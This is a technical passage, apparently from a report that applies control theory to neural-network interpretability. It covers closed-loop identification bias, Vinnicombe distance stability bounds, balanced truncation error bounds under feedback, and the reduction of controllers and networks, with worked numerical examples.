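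A small distance also limits how much robustness is lost. In *Control Theory Tutorial*, Frank (2018) warns against judging the effect of such changes from open-loop responses and instead gives a lower bound on the new margin, which is the old margin minus the distance. For P3 the bound is 0.69, and the actual margin is 0.70. In *Distance Measures, Robust Stability Conditions and Robust Performance Guarantees*, Papageorgiou and Lanzon prove a similar result for a broader family of distances. Under the same controller, a smaller distance guarantees a smaller change in closed-loop performance as well as a larger remaining margin.

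For an explanation of a network, the more useful case is a fixed plant with a changed controller. MathWorks gives a version of the bound that covers both:

arcsin b(new) ≥ arcsin b(old) − arcsin δ(plants) − arcsin δ(controllers)

The discrete system from the start of the report has a = 1.2 and b = 1, where b is the effect of the input, not the margin. The controller K = 0.5 stabilises it with a margin of 0.26. A simplified model that has learned K = 0.6 is only 0.08 away from that controller, so it is certain to stabilise the system too. K = 2.5, which made the loop unstable in the first section, is 0.66 away. This is more than the margin, so stability is not guaranteed.

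A large distance doesn't prove that a particular loop will fail. JuliaControl notes that P2 is stable and reasonably well damped with a feedback gain of 0.2 instead of 1. The gain could then rise more than fourfold before the loop became unstable. The distance also doesn't separate bad models from worse ones. The *Descriptor System Tools (DSTOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) reports the common criticism that many different systems lie at distance 1 from a given system, so the measure can't tell them apart.

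The distance also depends on units, because measuring the output in centimetres instead of metres multiplies P by 100. MathWorks therefore tells designers to weight the signals first, which requires judgement about which frequencies and signal sizes matter.

The most serious limitation for interpretability is that the Vinnicombe distance is defined for linear systems whose behaviour doesn't change over time, and neural networks are not linear. An engineer can linearise a driving network around steady travel down the middle of a lane and compute the distance there, but the guarantee covers only small deviations from that state and would not cover a skid, for example.

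Guerrero and colleagues estimate the distance without first building a model of the unknown system. They run the same input through the system and the model, find the frequencies at which d is large, strengthen those frequencies in the next input, and repeat. In simulations of gas turbines, their estimates came close to MATLAB's values. The method is for linear systems with one input and one output, and it can't be used on a fixed recording because the experimenter must be able to choose the inputs. But searching for the inputs that best reveal a difference could also be useful for nonlinear systems.

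### How often does output matching mislead?

The textbook examples show that a close match on a recording is neither sufficient (P1 and P2) nor necessary (P1 and P3) for similar behaviour in a loop. There is little evidence on how often output matching misleads in practice.

In *Small World Models*, a post based on his graduate course on feedback and learning, Recht (2026) asks whether examples like P1 and P2 point to a widespread problem and answers "Probably not." He doubts that most small robotics demonstrations need sophisticated robust control, although he makes an exception for complex aerospace systems. He still wants models to represent the signals and disturbances that will occur in use, and to account for delays between a command and the resulting action. P1 fails on the second point, so following his advice would have caught the problem.

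A month later, Recht sounded more cautious. In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), he writes that a model "needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", and that it is usually impossible to know those places in advance. The same post describes a study of autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion worked just as well as a more accurate one. Recht offers an experienced teacher's judgements and a few cases, but he doesn't count how often a model that matched outputs well has led to poor closed-loop behaviour.

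Papageorgiou and Lanzon say that aircraft designers usually develop a controller on one nominal model, then check it on others that represent different weights and centres of gravity. They also mention a Harrier jet that flew successfully with a controller based on this family of distances.

In the P2 example, the lags that P1 leaves out are harmless in a slow loop but destabilising in one fast enough for them to take up a quarter of a cycle. Suppose the driving network from the first section reacts one frame, or a tenth of a second, later than the tree that imitates it. For a steering correction that takes four seconds per cycle, the difference is 9° of lag, which most loops would tolerate. For a wobble of two and a half cycles per second it is 90°, about as much as P2's extra lags add at the point where its loop becomes unstable. The error would probably go unnoticed in gentle lane-keeping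 but could show up in hard, rapid corrections. A language model that reads its own text has no obvious counterpart to this frequency, so Recht's reassurance is hard to apply to that kind of loop.

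## Can a model be identified from data recorded inside a feedback loop?

The previous section compared known systems. Usually, researchers have to estimate at least one part of the loop from recordings of its inputs and outputs, which engineers call *identification*. Feedback can make this impossible, because very different systems can produce the same recording.

Take the one-equation system from the first section again, with y for its measured state and a random disturbance e at each step:

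y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t)

Suppose a system follows y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t), where a and b are unknown, and the controller is u(t) = −0.8 y(t). If a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the loop follows y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + e(t). It follows the same equation if a = 1.3 and b = 1.0. Every pair for which a − 0.8b = 0.5 fits any recording from this loop equally well.

The difference appears when the controller's gain changes. With a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the first pair gives y(t+1) = 0.8 y(t) + e(t), which is stable, while the second gives y(t+1) = 1.1 y(t) + e(t), which grows without bound.

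Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, work through a similar example and point out that knowing the controller's gain does not help. In the recording, u is always −0.8 times y, so their effects can't be separated, even with more data. The paper also shows that if the controller is linear, unchanging and free of noise, one can't in general establish from the finished recording that the estimated model is the right one.

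Engineers often have to use data recorded inside a feedback loop. According to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), the most common reason is probably that the data come from normal operation, with the controller running. Some plants are also unstable without a controller, or have feedback built into them.

### Adding a signal from outside

The usual remedy is *excitation*, which means adding variation from outside the loop. Here the engineer adds a known signal r to the controller's command:

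u(t) = −0.8 y(t) + r(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + b r(t) + e(t)

If r goes up by 1 for a single step, the next y goes up by 0.5 for the first pair and by 1.0 for the second. The size of this increase gives b, and a is then 0.5 + 0.8b.

The signal has to be large enough relative to the disturbance. Suppose r and e both vary at random from step to step, and r has half the standard deviation of e. A thousand steps then give an estimate of b with a standard error of about 0.06, which is easily small enough to distinguish the candidates 0.5 and 1.0. If r has only a tenth of the standard deviation of e, the standard error is about 0.3, and the two are hard to tell apart.

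Gustavsson and colleagues note that switching between two controller gains provides enough excitation without a separate signal. A gain of 0.8 gives the value of a − 0.8b, a gain of 0.2 gives the value of a − 0.2b, and the two equations together determine a and b. If a were known in advance, one gain would be enough to find b. A slower controller, in which u(t) depended on y(t−1) instead of y(t), would also work, because u(t) would no longer be proportional to y(t) and the ordinary disturbances would provide enough variation to estimate both numbers.

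### Noise that returns through the controller

Feedback also makes the input depend on earlier noise, which can bias an estimate even when there is plenty of excitation. Imagine a very simplified car whose sideways position depends only on the last steering command and a crosswind v:

y(t+1) = 0.5 u(t) + v(t+1)

The controller is again u(t) = −0.8 y(t) + r(t). Gusts last for a while, so v has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. The signal r also has a standard deviation of 1 but is uncorrelated between steps.

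Fitting a straight line to y(t+1) against u(t) would recover the true effect of 0.5 in open loop, but in closed loop it gives about 0.16, even with unlimited data. The controller steers against each gust while the gust is still blowing, so steering seems less effective than it is. Tripling r raises the estimate to 0.45, but no finite r eliminates the bias.

Another common method, *spectral analysis*, estimates the plant separately at each frequency. It divides a measure of how u and y vary together by the power of u. This works in open loop. In closed loop, with P for the plant and C for the controller, Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, gives the value that the estimate approaches:

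(P Φr − C* Φv) / (Φr + |C|² Φv)

Here Φr and Φv are the power of r and v at that frequency, and C* is the complex conjugate of C, which for a plain gain is just C. (Enqvist's slide has a minus sign in the denominator, but the same lecture's formula for the power of the input implies a plus.)

The expression equals P when there is no noise, and −1/C, the negative inverse of the controller, when there is no excitation. For example, with a gain of 0.8 and no excitation, the estimate is −1.25 for any plant, because u = −0.8y means that y = −1.25u holds exactly at every step of the recording. As a model of the plart, this estimate would score an R² of 1, although it contains no information about the plant. When both excitation and noise are present, the estimate is a mixture of P and −1/C.

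### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Engineers divide the methods for dealing with feedback into three groups. Forssell and Ljung's survey *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) shows that most of these methods are versions of the *prediction-error method*, which chooses the model that predicts the next output with the smallest squared error. They differ in how they describe the plant and the noise.

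The *direct* method uses only u and y and ignores the feedback. It works with any controller, even a complicated or unknown one, but the model must describe both the plant and the noise correctly. The straight-line fit to the car data failed because it assumed each gust was independent of earlier ones. Adding y(t) and u(t−1) to the regression lets the model predict the part of the gust that persists, and with enough data the estimated effect of steering becomes 0.5.

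Enqvist gives a formula for the error B that the direct method makes at each frequency when the noise model is wrong:

|B|² = (λ / Φu) × (Φu,e / Φu) × |H − Ĥ|²

Φu is the power of the input, and Φu,e is the part due to noise returning through the controller. H is the filter that turns unpredictable noise of variance λ into the actual disturbance, and Ĥ is the model's version of H. The bias is small if the input is strong, if little noise returns through the controller, or if the noise model is accurate.

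This is a reason not to fit a simplified model directly to closed-loop data. Enqvist recommends fitting a large model first and then reducing it. In an example with 10,000 samples, a first-order model that didn't properly describe the noise was clearly biased, even though the plant was first-order. A model with 150 coefficients was fairly accurate, and reducing it to first order made it more accurate.

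The *indirect* method estimates how y responds to r, which is an open-loop problem because r doesn't depend on the noise. It then uses the known controller to calculate the plant. In the car example, a steady r of 1 raises y by 0.357 on average, so the plant's effect is 0.357 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.357) = 0.5. The method works even if the noise model is wrong, but the engineer has to record r and know the controller exactly. If limits on the steering reduce the real gain to 0.6 and the engineer still uses 0.8, the estimate is 0.56 instead of 0.5.

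The resulting model may also be unstable in the loop where its data were recorded. *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller* (Codrons, Anderson and Gevers, 2002) examines controllers with an integrator, a very common component that adds up past errors. With these controllers, three of the four versions of the indirect method always produce a model that is unstable with the same controller that stabilised the real plant. This happens because the true closed-loop response contains a term that exactly cancels the integrator's pole, and an estimate with even a tiny error does not cancel it exactly.

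In the *joint input-output* method, the engineer measures how u and y each respond to r, then divides y's response by u's. A steady r of 1 raises u by 0.714 and y by 0.357, so the plant's effect is again 0.5. This doesn't require knowing the controller, so in the steering example it would give 0.5 even if the controller's real gain were 0.6. A *two-stage* version first estimates the part of u that comes from r, then fits y to only that part. Both usually need a recording of r, although some joint methods do without it.

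Enqvist says that the indirect and joint methods typically give noisier estimates than the direct one. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, find the same variance for all the methods they compare. However, their result is for very long recordings and models with very many parameters, and they note that this may hide differences between the methods. In their formula, only the part of the input that comes from r reduces the variance, so a controller that reacts strongly to noise makes the input larger without improving the estimate.

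### Putting the errors where the loop tolerates them

A simplified model is wrong somewhere, so it matters where. If a plant P and a model P̂ run with the same controller, their responses to r differ by

P / (1 + PC) − P̂ / (1 + P̂C) = (P − P̂) / ( (1 + PC)(1 + P̂C) )

The expression 1/(1 + PC) is called the *sensitivity function*. The formula multiplies the open-loop error by two sensitivity functions, one for the real loop and one for the model's loop. For P2 and its simplified model P1 under unit feedback, the combined factor is about 1/10,000 for a constant input but about 1.9 at 6.5 cycles per second. This is why P1's error mattered at that frequency but not for slow signals.

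*Identification for control* means choosing the experiment and the fitting method so that the model's errors fall where the intended loop tolerates them. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, explain that a closed-loop experiment automatically helps with this. If the engineer adds the signal r to the controller's output, r passes through the sensitivity function before reaching the plant. The plant's input is therefore strongest at the frequencies where the sensitivity is highest, and the model becomes most precise at those frequencies.

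Landau and colleagues also describe a method called *closed-loop output error*. The engineer simulates the candidate plant in a loop with the known controller, applies the same r as in the real experiment, and adjusts the candidate until the simulated output follows the real one. The candidate receives its own simulated past instead of the recorded inputs. Among several models, they recommend the one that best predicts the closed-loop behaviour.

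### The statistical case for closed-loop experiments

Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, make a different argument, which is about noise and doesn't depend on the model being too simple. An engineer collects N samples, fits a model of the plant and the noise, and computes a new controller from it. The goal is to get as close as possible to the *ideal controller*, the one that the same design method would produce from the true system. At each frequency, the expected squared error in the new controller is approximately

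(n/N) |H|² ( |D_H|² + (λ/Φr) |D_P + (D_P P + D_H H) C_rec|² )

Here n is the number of parameters, and D_P and D_H measure how strongly the new controller depends on the plant model and the noise model. C_rec is the controller in use during data recording. The right choice of C_rec makes the last term zero. In open loop C_rec is zero, which leaves D_P in that term, so open loop is not the best choice unless the new controller does not depend on the plant model.

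Gevers and colleagues find that, for the same input power, an open-loop experiment gives more accurate models of both plant and noise. Both this result and the previous one hold, because in closed loop the errors in the two models are correlated and can partly cancel when the engineer uses both models to design a controller. If the design uses only the plant model, this cancellation is impossible, and Gevers and colleagues say that open loop is then best.

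For two standard design methods, the best controller to run while recording data, C_rec, is the ideal controller, which is unknown before the experiment. Hjalmarsson and colleagues therefore suggest recording some data in open loop, computing a provisional controller from it, and recording the rest with that controller running. They prove that this works better than recording all the data in open loop if the number of samples N is large enough.

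In simulations with 1,000 samples, using open-loop data led to a performance loss 14 times as large as using data collected with the ideal controller running, and 74 times as large when the excitation was weaker. These ratios overstate the benefit of closed-loop data, because the input variance was also about 9 and 54 times as large in closed loop. With equal input variance, closed-loop data still gave an improvement of more than 50%, according to the paper. When the open-loop part of a mixed experiment was too short, the provisional controller sometimes made the real system unstable.

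The proof assumes a linear system, a controller that depends smoothly on the model at each frequency, and a model flexible enough to describe the true system exactly. The smoothness assumption generally excludes some widely used designs, including H-infinity control. Simplified models can't describe the true system exactly, so the theorem doesn't justify fitting them in closed loop. The case for fitting them this way depends on the sensitivity argument, which Hjalmarsson and colleagues describe as heuristic and supported by simulations.

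### Neural models of feedback-stabilised systems

Most of these results are for linear systems. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) extended the indirect method to neural networks, and *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) developed it further. Here the neural network models the plant, and the controller is known.

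Their plant model consists of a trainable network S and a copy of the controller. The copy subtracts from the model's input whatever the controller would have added. When the model runs in a loop with the real controller and there is no noise, the controller and its copy cancel, and S receives only the external signal r. They build S from a type of network that is stable whatever its weights are, so the whole loop is stable. They also prove that every plant the controller stabilises can take this form, including plants that are unstable on their own. The guarantee requires the controller to be stable, which excludes controllers with integrators.

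To train the model, the team fits S to predict y from r, then adds the copy of the controller to recover the plant. This removes the bias that feedback causes in linear systems. Some bias remains in nonlinear systems, but it shrinks with the square of the noise.

Meroi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated plant that is unstable without control, training each type of model 40 times. The controller failed to stabilise 25% of the models from an ordinary direct method and 2.5% of those from a neural version of closed-loop output error. It stabilised every model with the new structure, as the proof guarantees. Even with this structure, though, training by the direct method, which used recorded values of u, produced a model of a stable plant, whereas training by the indirect method reproduced the instability.

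A second experiment used a simulated robot that is stable on its own. The team scored predictions on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the trajectory's average. With weak excitation, the directly trained version of the new model passed the closed-loop test but scored −28 in open loop. Like the two pairs of a and b, it fitted the loop even though its model of the plant was wrong. With an excitation signal at least five times as large, the gap between the direct and indirect methods closed. Increasing the measurement noise from 0.1 to 2 then reduced the direct version's open-loop score from 82.9 to −7.0, and the indirect version's from 86.7 to 60.9.

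These tests all used simulated plants. The indirect method needs a recording of r, which logs from normal operation usually lack.

### When the network is the controller

Engineers developed these results mainly for estimating the plant, the system being controlled. In interpretability, the unknown part of the loop is usually the controller, so applying the results to explanations of networks is an inference.

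A small invented example suggests that the problem carries over. Let p be a car's distance from the lane centre, w its sideways speed, and u the steering command:

p(t+1) = p(t) + w(t)

w(t+1) = w(t) + u(t)

Suppose the network has learned u = −0.5p − 1.5w. On a windless day, w equals −0.5p after one step, whatever the car's starting position and speed, and this remains true while the car returns to the centre. Substituting −0.5p for w in the network's rule gives u = 0.25p. A simplified model that uses only this shorter rule therefore matches every command after the first step.

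The shorter rule is badly wrong as an explanation. According to it, the network steers away from the lane centre, and more strongly the further away the car is. In the recording, these commands only slowed the car's return to the centre. If the simplified model drives, any small push off the recorded path grows by half at every step.

Changing one input distinguishes the two rules. If a researcher raises p by 1 and leaves w alone, the network's command falls by 0.5, while the simplified model's rises by 0.25. This change plays the same role as r. Disturbances such as wind, which make a plant harder to estimate, can also help in estimating the controller, because they break the fixed relation between p and w. With wind, a regression would recover both of the network's gains exactly, as long as the recording includes everything the network receives and the network adds no randomness.

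The bias can return if the explanation leaves out some of the network's inputs. Suppose the driving network also slows down in rain, but the decision tree receives only speed and distance. The effect of rain then acts as noise in the tree's data. Because rain also changes the car's later speed, the tree may attribute this effect to speed.

The same reasoning applies to activations inside a network. If two internal features always rise and fall together during normal operation, you can't tell from a log of activations which of them a later layer uses, but you can find out by overwriting one and leaving the other alone. Choosing a language model's tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, also adds some variation from outside the network, so text generated this way should make it easier to tell rival explanations apart than text made by always taking the most likely token.

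Unlike engineers who work on industrial plants, interpretability researchers can copy the network out of its loop and give it any input. But an artificial input or activation may never occur in the loop, and Geng and colleagues' results on circuits suggest that using such inputs or activations can change which explanation looks better. Making small changes to states from real trajectories seems safer, although it may miss what happens when the system moves far from those states, as a car does in a skid.

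If the plant is known, as with a simulator, a researcher can also fit the simplified model inside the loop. Landau and colleagues note that their closed-loop methods can also estimate simplified controllers if the roles of plant and controller are swapped. For a network, the researcher would let the simplified model control the plant during fitting and adjust the model until its trajectory follows the network's. The shorter steering rule would fail this test as soon as a gust pushed the car off the recorded path.

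## Do error bounds for reduced-order models survive feedback?

Someone who already has the equations of a large system can shrink them directly instead of estimating a simplified model from recordings. The result is a *reduced-order model*, a dynamical model with fewer state variables than the original. *Balanced truncation*, a standard method for stable linear systems, comes with an upper bound on the smaller model's error, which is a much stronger guarantee than a good average score. But the bound applies when both models receive the same input, and in a feedback loop they usually don't.

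### Balanced truncation step by step

A system with two state variables is enough to show the method:

G(s) = 1/(s + 1) + 0.1/(s + 10)

This is a slow system and a fast one side by side. They share the input u, and the output y is the sum of their outputs. With x₁ and x₂ for the two states, the equations are:

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + u

rate of change of x₂ = −10 x₂ + 0.316 u

y = x₁ + 0.316 x₂

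(The number 0.316 is the square root of 0.1.) For a constant input, the fast part contributes only about 1% of the output, so the obvious simplification is to drop x₂, which leaves 1/(s + 1) and a worst-case error of 0.01. Balanced truncation does a little better by first looking for the best combination of x₁ and x₂ to keep. Below, the *energy* of a signal is the total of its square over time.

1. **Reachability.** The engineer works out how easily the input can push the system into each state. With A for the matrix that has −1 and −10 on its diagonal, and b for the input weights 1 and 0.316, the *reachability Gramian* is the matrix W that solves AW + WAᵀ + bbᵀ = 0. Its diagonal entries here are 0.5 and 0.005, and its off-diagonal entry is 0.0287. States in directions where W is large take little input energy to reach.
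2. **Observability.** The *observability Gramian* gives the energy that appears at the output if the system starts in a given state and receives no further input. The equation is the same with Aᵀ in place of A and the output weights in place of b. In this example the two Gramians are equal, because the input and output weights are the same.
3. **Balancing.** A change of coordinates makes both Gramians diagonal and equal to each other. The diagonal entries are the *Hankel singular values*, which are also the square roots of the eigenvalues of the product of the two Gramians. Here they are 0.5017 and 0.0033.
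4. **Truncation.** The engineer deletes the coordinates with small singular values.

Bringing the first balanced coordinate from 0 to 1 takes about 2 units of input energy, and the system then releases about 0.5 units at the output. For the second coordinate, the figures are about 300 and 0.0033, so it is hard to reach and hard to observe. Judging a coordinate by only one of these properties would be risky, because a state that is hard to reach can still have a large effect on the output once reached.

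The coordinate to keep is 0.998 x₁ + 0.058 x₂, and the reduced model is

Gr(s) = 1.0335 / (s + 1.0301)

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese prove in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that truncating a stable system in this way keeps it stable, provided no singular value appears in both the kept and the discarded part.

### What the bound guarantees

According to Guiver and Opmeer (2014), in *Model Reduction by Balanced Truncation for Systems with Nuclear Hankel Operators*, Moore first proposed the method, and Enns and Glover independently found the error bound:

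worst-case gain of (G − Gr) ≤ 2 × (sum of the discarded Hankel singular values)

In the example, the bound is 2 × 0.0033, or about 0.0067. If both systems start at rest and receive the same input, the difference between their outputs is at most 0.67% of the size of the input, where size again means the square root of energy. This holds whether the input is steady, jumps suddenly or varies rapidly, and even if it has never been recorded. The worst-case gain covers every frequency, unlike the step test of P1 and P2.

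An engineer can also compute the bound before building the reduced model, since it depends only on the singular values, and use it to decide how many states to keep. Guiver and Opmeer extend it to some systems with infinitely many state variables, such as a rod heated at one end, as long as the singular values have a finite sum.

The bound can be loose when several values are discarded, but it is exact when only one is discarded. Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2022), in *On the Tightness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound*, extend this result to a wider class of systems with one input and one output, and show that the error reaches the bound for constant inputs. In the example, a constant input of 1 produces an output of 1.0100 in the full system and 1.0033 in the reduced model, so the error equals the bound of 0.0067.

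This reduced model would also score highly on output matching, with an R² of about 0.9996 when the input is random noise with equal power at every frequency.

### The same error inside a loop

Now suppose that a fraction k of the output returns to the input, so that u = r + k y, where r is a signal from outside. This is positive feedback, as in the squealing public-address system from the first section. The gain from r to y becomes G/(1 − kG). For a constant r, the two models give:

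| Feedback k | Full system | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5025 | 0.5008 |
| 0 (no loop) | 1.0100 | 1.0033 |
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 60 |
| 0.995 | unstable | 594 |

With k = 0.98, each trip around the loop multiplies a constant signal by 0.9898 in the full system and by 0.9833 in the reduced one. Because both numbers are just below 1, the signal adds up to a large total over many trips, and the small difference between the numbers changes that total substantially. With k = 0.995, the two numbers are 1.005 and 0.998. The full system's output then grows without limit, doubling about every 139 units of time, while the reduced model's output settles. An engineer who tested only the reduced model would wrongly conclude that the loop was safe.

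None of this contradicts the bound, which compares the two models' outputs for the same input u. In the loop, each model's input includes its own output, so the inputs differ. When k is 0.98 and r is 1, the full system eventually receives an input of 98 and the reduced model an input of 60.

The example depends on the loop being within about 1% of instability. With k = 0.5, the models differ by only about 1%, and with negative feedback the error is a quarter of its open-loop size. A reduced model with a small bound will probably work well in a loop with plenty of margin. But the bound depends only on G, so it doesn't measure how much margin the loop has.

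The size of the error isn't the only thing that matters, either. Varga and Anderson (2003), in *Accuracy-enhancing methods for balancing-related frequency-weighted model and controller reduction*, favour a variant called *singular perturbation approximation*. Instead of deleting the weak coordinate, it assumes that the coordinate settles instantly. For this system it gives

1.0064 / (s + 1.0030) + 0.0067

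This model also has one state variable and a worst-case error of 0.0067, but its error is largest for very fast inputs and zero for constant ones. In the loop with k = 0.98, its gain is 99, like the full system's. With k = 0.995, it is unstable and grows at almost exactly the same rate as the full system. In a loop that amplified fast signals instead, the truncated model could well be better.

### Weighting the error by the rest of the loop

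The part to simplify is usually the controller. In *Controller Reduction*, Anderson and Liu (1989) argue that it is often best to treat simplifying it as a *frequency-weighted* approximation problem, in which the rest of the loop determines how much errors count at each frequency.

Let P be the plant, C the original controller and Cr the reduced one, with negative feedback. Running Cr is the same as running C with an extra path through the difference Cr − C. An error in the command reaches the plant's output with a gain of P/(1 + PC), then passes through Cr − C and returns as a new error. If it always comes back smaller than it left, it can't build up. This is the *small-gain condition*:

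| (Cr − C) × P / (1 + PC) | < 1 at every frequency

It is Åström's rule from earlier, applied to an error in the controller instead of the plant.

The worked example fits this pattern if G is the controller and k is the plant. Since the feedback is positive, the weight is k/(1 − kG), which at k = 0.98 is 96 for constant inputs and about 1 for fast ones. The truncated model's weighted error is 96 × 0.0067, or 0.64. This is below 1, so the condition guarantees stability, although the gain is 40% too low. The other one-state model has a weighted error below 0.007. The two models were equally good by the unweighted bound, but their weighted errors differ by a factor of about 100.

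Someone who has only the reduced model and its error bound can instead start from the loop with Gr and check whether an error of up to 0.0067 could destabilise it. The check rules this out for every positive k below about 0.990, the value at which the full loop becomes unstable. Usually the check would fail at a smaller k than the one that destabilises the full loop. It is exact here because the true error is as large as the bound allows and acts in the most harmful direction.

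The classical form of the result also requires C and Cr to have the same number of unstable poles and none on the border between stable and unstable. A contrived example shows why. Suppose the plant is 1/(s + 1), which is stable without a controller, so C is 0, and suppose Cr is 0.01/(s − 1). The gain of Cr is at most 0.01 at any frequency, and the weighted error is no larger. But Cr has an unstable pole at 1, and feedback through this plant only moves it to 0.995, so the loop is unstable.

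Varga and Anderson therefore split the controller into stable and unstable parts and reduce only the stable part. They use Enns's method to compute the Gramians for the stable part combined with its weights. To preserve performance as well as stability, they weight the error by both P/(1 + PC) and 1/(1 + PC), which closely resembles the previous section's formula with two sensitivity functions. With weights on both sides, Enns's method can reduce a stable part to an unstable one. An earlier remedy fails for these weights because some terms cancel, so Varga and Anderson modify the Gramians to guarantee stability.

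Weighting limits how general an explanation can be. The weight contains the plant P, so a reduced controller that passes for one plant may fail for another. If an engineer simplifies a driving network with weights for a light car on a dry road, the guarantee doesn't carry over to a loaded van.

### From stability to performance

A loop can be stable and still perform badly. In *On Controller Reduction in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Performance Bounds*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2022) bound the performance loss for *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control. LQG control minimises the long-run average of the squared output plus the squared command, while random noise disturbs the plant and the measurements. The paper notes that a tight open-loop bound on the controller does not by itself give a tight bound on closed-loop performance.

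Write δ for the worst-case gain of Cr − C, and β for the worst-case gain of P/(1 + PC). If Cr − C is stable and δβ is less than 1, the reduced controller stabilises the plant, and

cost with Cr ≤ (cost with C + extra terms) / (1 − δβ)²

The extra terms depend on the loop and shrink to zero as the error does. For small errors, the relative increase in cost is therefore at most roughly proportional to δ. With balanced truncation, the engineer can check the condition before reducing the model, because it holds whenever the sum of the discarded singular values is below 1/(2β).

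In the worked example with k = 0.98, β is 96, so this limit is 0.0052, and the discarded value of 0.0033 is below it. But δβ is 0.64, so the denominator alone would raise the bound on the cost almost eightfold. A reduced controller can therefore pass the stability test easily and still have a performance guarantee too weak to be useful.

Earlier performance bounds mostly covered controllers that estimate the plant's state using an internal copy of the plant's equations. Ren and colleagues drop this assumption, which matters for interpretability because there is no reason to expect a trained network to have that structure. They also prove a version of the stability result that doesn't require equal numbers of unstable poles. For controllers with one input and one output, this sometimes makes it possible to remove an unstable part.

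In one of their numerical examples, the controller has three state variables, one of them unstable. They keep the unstable variable and reduce the other two to one. Balanced truncation leaves the cost very close to the original. Deleting one of the original modes instead, as in dropping x₂ above, gives a slightly higher cost and a larger worst-case error.

Another approach, *LQG balanced truncation*, takes the loop into account from the start by replacing the two Gramians with matrices from the design of an LQG controller. Breiten, Morandin and Schulze (2021), in *Error bounds for port-Hamiltonian model and controller reduction based on system balancing*, describe its error bound, which uses the gap metric, a relative of the Vinnicombe distance. They also design LQG controllers that, like the plants they study, can't generate energy. Connecting two such systems in the right way gives a third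 that can't generate energy either, so stability follows from the structure of the loop and doesn't depend on a small error.

All these results need the equations of both the plant and the controller, and they share the Vinnicombe distance's restriction to linear systems.

### A worst-case bound between two networks

One way to apply the theory to a network is to linearise it, as Moon (2025) does in *From Black-Box to White-Box* for two toy networks with four and six hidden neurons. Moon calculates how small changes to a chosen input affect each neuron and how small changes to neurons affect the output, then computes Hankel singular values from the results. When a neuron saturates, so that it hardly responds to its input, the largest singular value shrinks and other neurons become more important. This ranking of neurons is valid only near the chosen input. The linear model also does not include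 time, so the bound applies to single small changes rather than whole input signals.

Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, bound the error without linearising. Given a large network f, they construct a smaller network g such that, for every input x in a chosen box,

‖f(x) − g(x)‖² ≤ γ₁ ‖x‖² + γ₂

The method finds the weights of g and the numbers γ₁ and γ₂ in a single optimisation. This is difficult because the activation function makes the network nonlinear, so Drummond and colleagues replace the function with inequalities that it always satisfies. For example, the common ReLU function outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is therefore never negative and never below its input, and the output multiplied by the difference between the two is always zero. After a further approximation, constraints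 like these turn the problem into a *semidefinite programme*, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

The bound is conservative because it holds for any function that satisfies the inequalities, including functions much worse than the real one. In the first example, the large network has one input between −10 and 10 and ten hidden neurons with random weights. The actual error always stayed well below the bound. Adding neurons to the small network steadily lowered the bound but sometimes raised the actual worst-case error, so an engineer who used the bound to choose between sizes might pick a worse network.

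In the second example, the large network has four layers of four neurons, and the small one has three layers of three. The small network followed some of the variation in the output. Drummond and colleagues also pruned the large network to about the same number of connections by deleting the 32 smallest of its 56 weights. The pruned network's output did not change with the input. This comparison favours the new method, because people normally retrain a network after pruning it, and they acknowledge that retraining might have restored its performance. They used such small examples partly because semidefinite programmes become very slow to solve as networks grow.

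This bound covers every state in the box, including those missing from the recording, which is what the drifting car needed. The bound alone does not establish how a closed loop behaves, but it can form part of a guarantee that does. For example, if the large network's command is −0.5x throughout the box in the discrete loop from the first section, with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the next state is 0.7x. If the small network's command always stays within 0.25|x| of the large one's, the next state is at most 0.95 times as large as the current one. The state then shrinks at every step and never leaves the box, so the small network stabilises the plant too.

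This argument is the small-gain condition again, with γ₁ limiting the error in proportion to the state, and it requires γ₂ to be zero. If the small network can be wrong by a fixed 0.01 even when x is zero, the state may settle up to 0.033 away from its target. The guarantee also no longer holds if the state leaves the box. A usable guarantee would therefore need a model of the plant as well as the bound, and nobody can yet compute the bound for a network of practical size.

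### Depth as time

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, apply balanced truncation to language models by treating a transformer's layers as time steps. The state at step ℓ is the *residual stream*, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, at layer ℓ and one position in the text. The input is what the attention heads add to this vector, which Dhor and Chen call the attention write. The MLP layer then turns the sum into the next state.

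These dynamics aren't linear, so Dhor and Chen first make them approximately linear. They choose a list of functions of the state and fit matrices A and B so that

functions at the next layer ≈ A × (functions at this layer) + B × (attention write)

This is a finite version of the *Koopman operator*, which describes a nonlinear system by how functions of its state change over time. The approximation is exact if each function's value at the next layer is always a linear combination of the current values plus a linear effect of the attention write. Balanced truncation can then shrink the linear model.

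The classical bound allows for any input, but attention writes are not arbitrary. Dhor and Chen measure their covariance on ordinary text and build it into the reachability Gramian, so that states which only unusual attention writes can reach count for less. The bound keeps its form, with the error measured relative to typical inputs:

worst-case gain of the weighted error ≤ 2 × (sum of the discarded weighted singular values)

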